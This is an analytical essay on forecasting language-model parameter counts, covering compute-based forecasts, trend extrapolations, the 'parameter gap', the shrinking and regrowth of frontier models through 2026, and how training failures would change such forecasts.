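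Cannell almost ignored parameters in a forecast made the same year. In this model, ability depends on the total compute used to train a network or, for a brain, the total used while it matures. A honey bee uses about 10¹⁷ operations, a cat 2 × 10²¹ and a human 10²⁵, compared with 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Parameters matter only because the network needs enough of them to store what it learns. Cannell expected AI to match humans between 2026 and 2032 and put the chance of this happening by 2032 at 75%.

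This is close to the purest form of the resource reading, since new algorithms rarely limit progress. It also leads to a very different model size from Cotra's. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model with 290 billion parameters, while the 10³¹ FLOP in her shortest-horizon case can train one with 290 trillion. Published training runs have now reached Cannell's figure for the human brain, about when Cannell forecast, and the forecast period for human-level AI has only just begun. But if efficiency triples each year, a forecast based only on compute will be off by a factor of more than 200 after five years. Cannell's 17 examples, ranked partly by intuition, are too few to rule that out.

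### Why language models started growing faster

Other forecasters extended past trends. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), by Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón, lists the sizes of 139 systems built since 1952. From 2000, parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months. Between 2016 and 2018, the parameter counts of language models began to double every four to eight months. The article also gives a range of three to five months, judged by eye, so the rate was never very precise. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón chose systems that seemed notable and warned that their data were noisy and biased, partly towards models built to test how large a model could be.

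They found no jump around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning took over image recognition. They left open what had caused the later one.

One explanation is that a better architecture arrived. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all the tokens in a training passage at once, while earlier language networks had to process them in order. Transformers therefore make better use of parallel hardware, and their loss keeps falling as they grow. If this is the whole explanation, a limit in the methods had kept language models small, and another such limit could appear.

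Another explanation is that laboratories switched the field of their largest experiments, which were mostly in image recognition until about 2015, then in games, and in language from about 2019. The compute used in the largest experiments may have grown smoothly throughout, but game-playing systems use far more compute per parameter. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, but its training took almost 100,000 times as much compute. Much of the difference arose because AlphaZero had to generate its own games, running its network hundreds of times for every move. The largest models would therefore have stopped growing while laboratories concentrated on games, then grown suddenly when laboratories turned to language.

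This explanation fits image recognition less well, because image networks did not make a similar jump in size after AlexNet's success. They may have stayed small because researchers kept training them on the same dataset, ImageNet, which limited how large a network was worth building.

The two explanations are compatible, since laboratories had more reason to invest in language once transformers worked well on it. Neither involves a new optimiser or a new form of regularisation. Adam and residual connections, for example, were in use before language models began to grow rapidly. That supports the resource explanation for the years after 2018, though it doesn't show that the same methods would have worked as well without the transformer.

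### The parameter gap

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, extended the list to 237 systems. They found that from 2020 onwards, many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few were in between.

A single trend line through all the models from 2018 to 2022 has model size doubling every four months, but it accounts for only 31% of the variation. When the two groups are considered separately, models below the gap doubled in size every eight months, and those above it did not grow.

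Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations. The first is the extra engineering needed to split a model across chips, known as parallelism. Training with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight, its gradient, two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight. A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 320 gigabytes, which is all the memory in a server with eight of the 40-gigabyte processors that were common in 2020. A larger model has to be spread over several servers, which exchange data more slowly and need different software. A developer who has done that engineering has little reason to stop at 30 billion parameters.

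The second explanation is that GPT-3 was ten times larger than earlier systems, so developers who wanted to beat it built models at least as large, while the others built the cheapest model that would beat smaller rivals.

If the first explanation is right, the difficulty of training larger models affected which sizes developers chose. It made some sizes a poor choice, though not impossible, and pushed some developers towards larger models. Villalobos and colleagues thought similar constraints might cause further jumps in size. This constraint does not seem to have lasted, because the institute that publishes the K2 training logs has since trained models with 32 and 36 billion parameters.

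### Extending the trend to 2026

Suppose that a forecaster had started with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in mid-2020 and assumed a doubling every eight months. December 2026 is 78 months later, so the prediction is

175 billion × 2^(78/8) ≈ 150 trillion

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time and the starting point:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Prediction for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
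| GPT-3, 175 billion, mid-2020 | 4 months | 130,000 trillion |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, mid-2020 | 8 months | 150 trillion |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, mid-2020 | 18 to 24 months | 1.7 to 3.5 trillion |
| Largest models below the gap, 20 billion, mid-2022 | 8 months | 2.2 trillion |

Of the released models with disclosed sizes that 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026) ("8 trillion: Liang Wenfeng joins the race for size") mentioned in September, the largest was Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The 150 trillion figure is more than 50 times too high. The slower doubling time from before 2018 would have given nearly the right answer, and so would applying the eight-month trend to the models it came from. Either success would have been partly luck, because Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model and GPT-3 is not, and nobody in 2020 had a good reason to expect the older rate to return.

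The faster trends could not have continued even if every training run had gone perfectly. At 20 tokens per parameter, training an ordinary model with 150 trillion parameters would take 3,000 trillion tokens and 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 90 times the text and nearly 300,000 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Smaller models, then larger ones

For about two years, the best models became smaller. Developers rarely disclose the sizes of closed models, so this table separates published figures from outside estimates.

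| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unknown | Estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | Unknown | Estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 400 billion | Unknown | Estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Disclosed |
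| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 8 trillion | Unknown | Estimate |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |

The estimates for 2023 and 2024 come from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) and are based partly on prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also generated text two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version. GPT-4o is therefore probably much smaller than GPT-4. Erdil puts it at about an eighth of the size and says this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more of a guess. Open models also suggest that frontier models have become smaller, because Mistral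 Large 2 and Llama 3.3, with 123 and 70 billion parameters, did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

Erdil gives several reasons why models shrank. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, so running costs began to matter more than training costs, and developers trained small models on more text or distilled them from large ones. Developers also moved from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Models that reason at length before they answer have to generate text cheaply. Developers could also use compute to produce better training text instead of to train a larger network. None of these reasons involves a failure of optimisation or regularisation. Companies might not admit to such a failure, but Erdil's reasons are enough to explain the shrinkage without one.

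Some people thought the change was permanent. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after GPT-4's release that the race for more parameters resembled the old race for faster processor clocks, which had reached a dead end. His prediction held up well for the next two years but poorly in 2026.

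Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because a change of scaling rule can happen only once. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Outsiders can't check this because companies have not disclosed the sizes. He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold in three years, a forecast that has held so far, though the period has not ended. 凤凰网's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) ("Foreign media: ByteDance trains a 10-trillion-parameter model") relays industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, roughly four and three times the estimate for GPT-4.

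Growth is clearest among Chinese developers, who publish their sizes more often. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters. In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). Alibaba projects that its Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 models will reach 5 to 10 trillion, according to its announcement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is pretraining a model with as many as 10 trillion, according to people quoted by the Financial Times and cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026). The sizes of Qwen 4.5, Qwen 5 and the ByteDance model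 are plans, and ByteDance will not settle on an exact size until later.

DeepSeek provides the most direct evidence for the resource explanation. It used to rely on money from its founder's investment fund and had limited access to advanced chips. By its own account, the final training of DeepSeek-V3 cost only $5.6 million. In June 2026 it raised about $7.4 billion from outside investors, and by September it was close to raising a similar amount again. 虎嗅网 reports that it is now training a model with about 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion, five times the size of V4-Pro. Money may not be the only reason for the larger models, because DeepSeek has also improved its methods for preventing loss spikes and wants models that can handle long tasks with many different steps. The 8-trillion-parameter model is still only a plan, and training it may prove difficult.

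Not everyone agrees that models have started growing again. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) reports an analysis by the research firm Omdia that found the largest models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Growth of 5% a year adds up to about 28% over five years. The analysis appeared in May 2026, before Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The growth rate also depends on which models are counted as the largest in the first year.

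It also depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K3 has a much larger total, but it uses only 60% as many parameters for each token as GPT-3, and a fifth as many as PaLM did in 2022. The brain-based forecasts were mostly about networks that use every parameter for every input. Among models whose size has been disclosed, networks of that kind stopped getting larger in 2022.

### How much training problems change a forecast

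If model size grows as the square root of compute, losing 5% of the compute to failed training makes the model about 2.5% smaller (√0.95 ≈ 0.975). With compute growing fourfold a year, a developer makes up the loss in about two weeks.

Other uncertainties are far larger:

| Change in the forecast | Effect on predicted size |
|---|---|
| 5% of compute lost to failed training | 2.5% smaller |
| Failed training adds 36% to the compute of the final run, the highest estimate for the institute's 375B model | 14% smaller |
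| An optimiser that is worth twice the compute | 41% larger |
| Kaplan and colleagues' exponent instead of 0.5, over a hundredfold rise in compute | 2.9 times larger |
| 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 5 times smaller |
| Total parameters instead of active ones, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 times larger |
| 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁸ | 1,000 times larger |

Within this range of cases, whether optimisation is completely or only mostly solved makes little difference to a forecast of model size. Knowing how much money developers will have, whether they will use mixtures of experts and how much they will care about running costs would improve the forecast more. The scaling rule also affects the forecast more than any realistic rate of failed runs does.

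Fear of failed training runs could affect model size more than the failures themselves. A developer whose budget covers only one attempt at the largest possible run may prefer to keep half of it for a second attempt. The resulting model would then be 29% smaller than the largest possible, even if the first attempt succeeds.

Instability would also matter more if it grew with scale. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute meant losing another 20% of the remaining useful compute. After a hundredfold increase, 64% would remain, and the model would be 8 times larger instead of 10. After a ten-thousandfold increase, it would be 64 times larger instead of 100. Over the first hundredfold increase, even this growing loss changes the forecast less than the choice of scaling rule does.

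The usual formula would overestimate model size if there were a limit above which no known remedy could make ordinary networks train stably. If that limit were 3 trillion parameters, a developer using 20 tokens per parameter would reach it at about 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁹ FLOP, the formula predicts 29 trillion parameters, almost ten times too many, and the error would keep growing with the budget. Developers could still use the extra compute in other ways, such as training on more text or adding experts, but they could not use it to pass each token through a larger network.

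There is no evidence so far of such a limit, since cost explains well enough why models shrank in 2023 and 2024. But there is little evidence about networks that use all their parameters for every token. The largest disclosed one is still about the size of PaLM, and Cotra's central estimate is more than 500 times larger. A forecaster who sees a one-in-ten chance of a limit somewhere in that range should hardly change the median forecast, but should make the lower end much lower.
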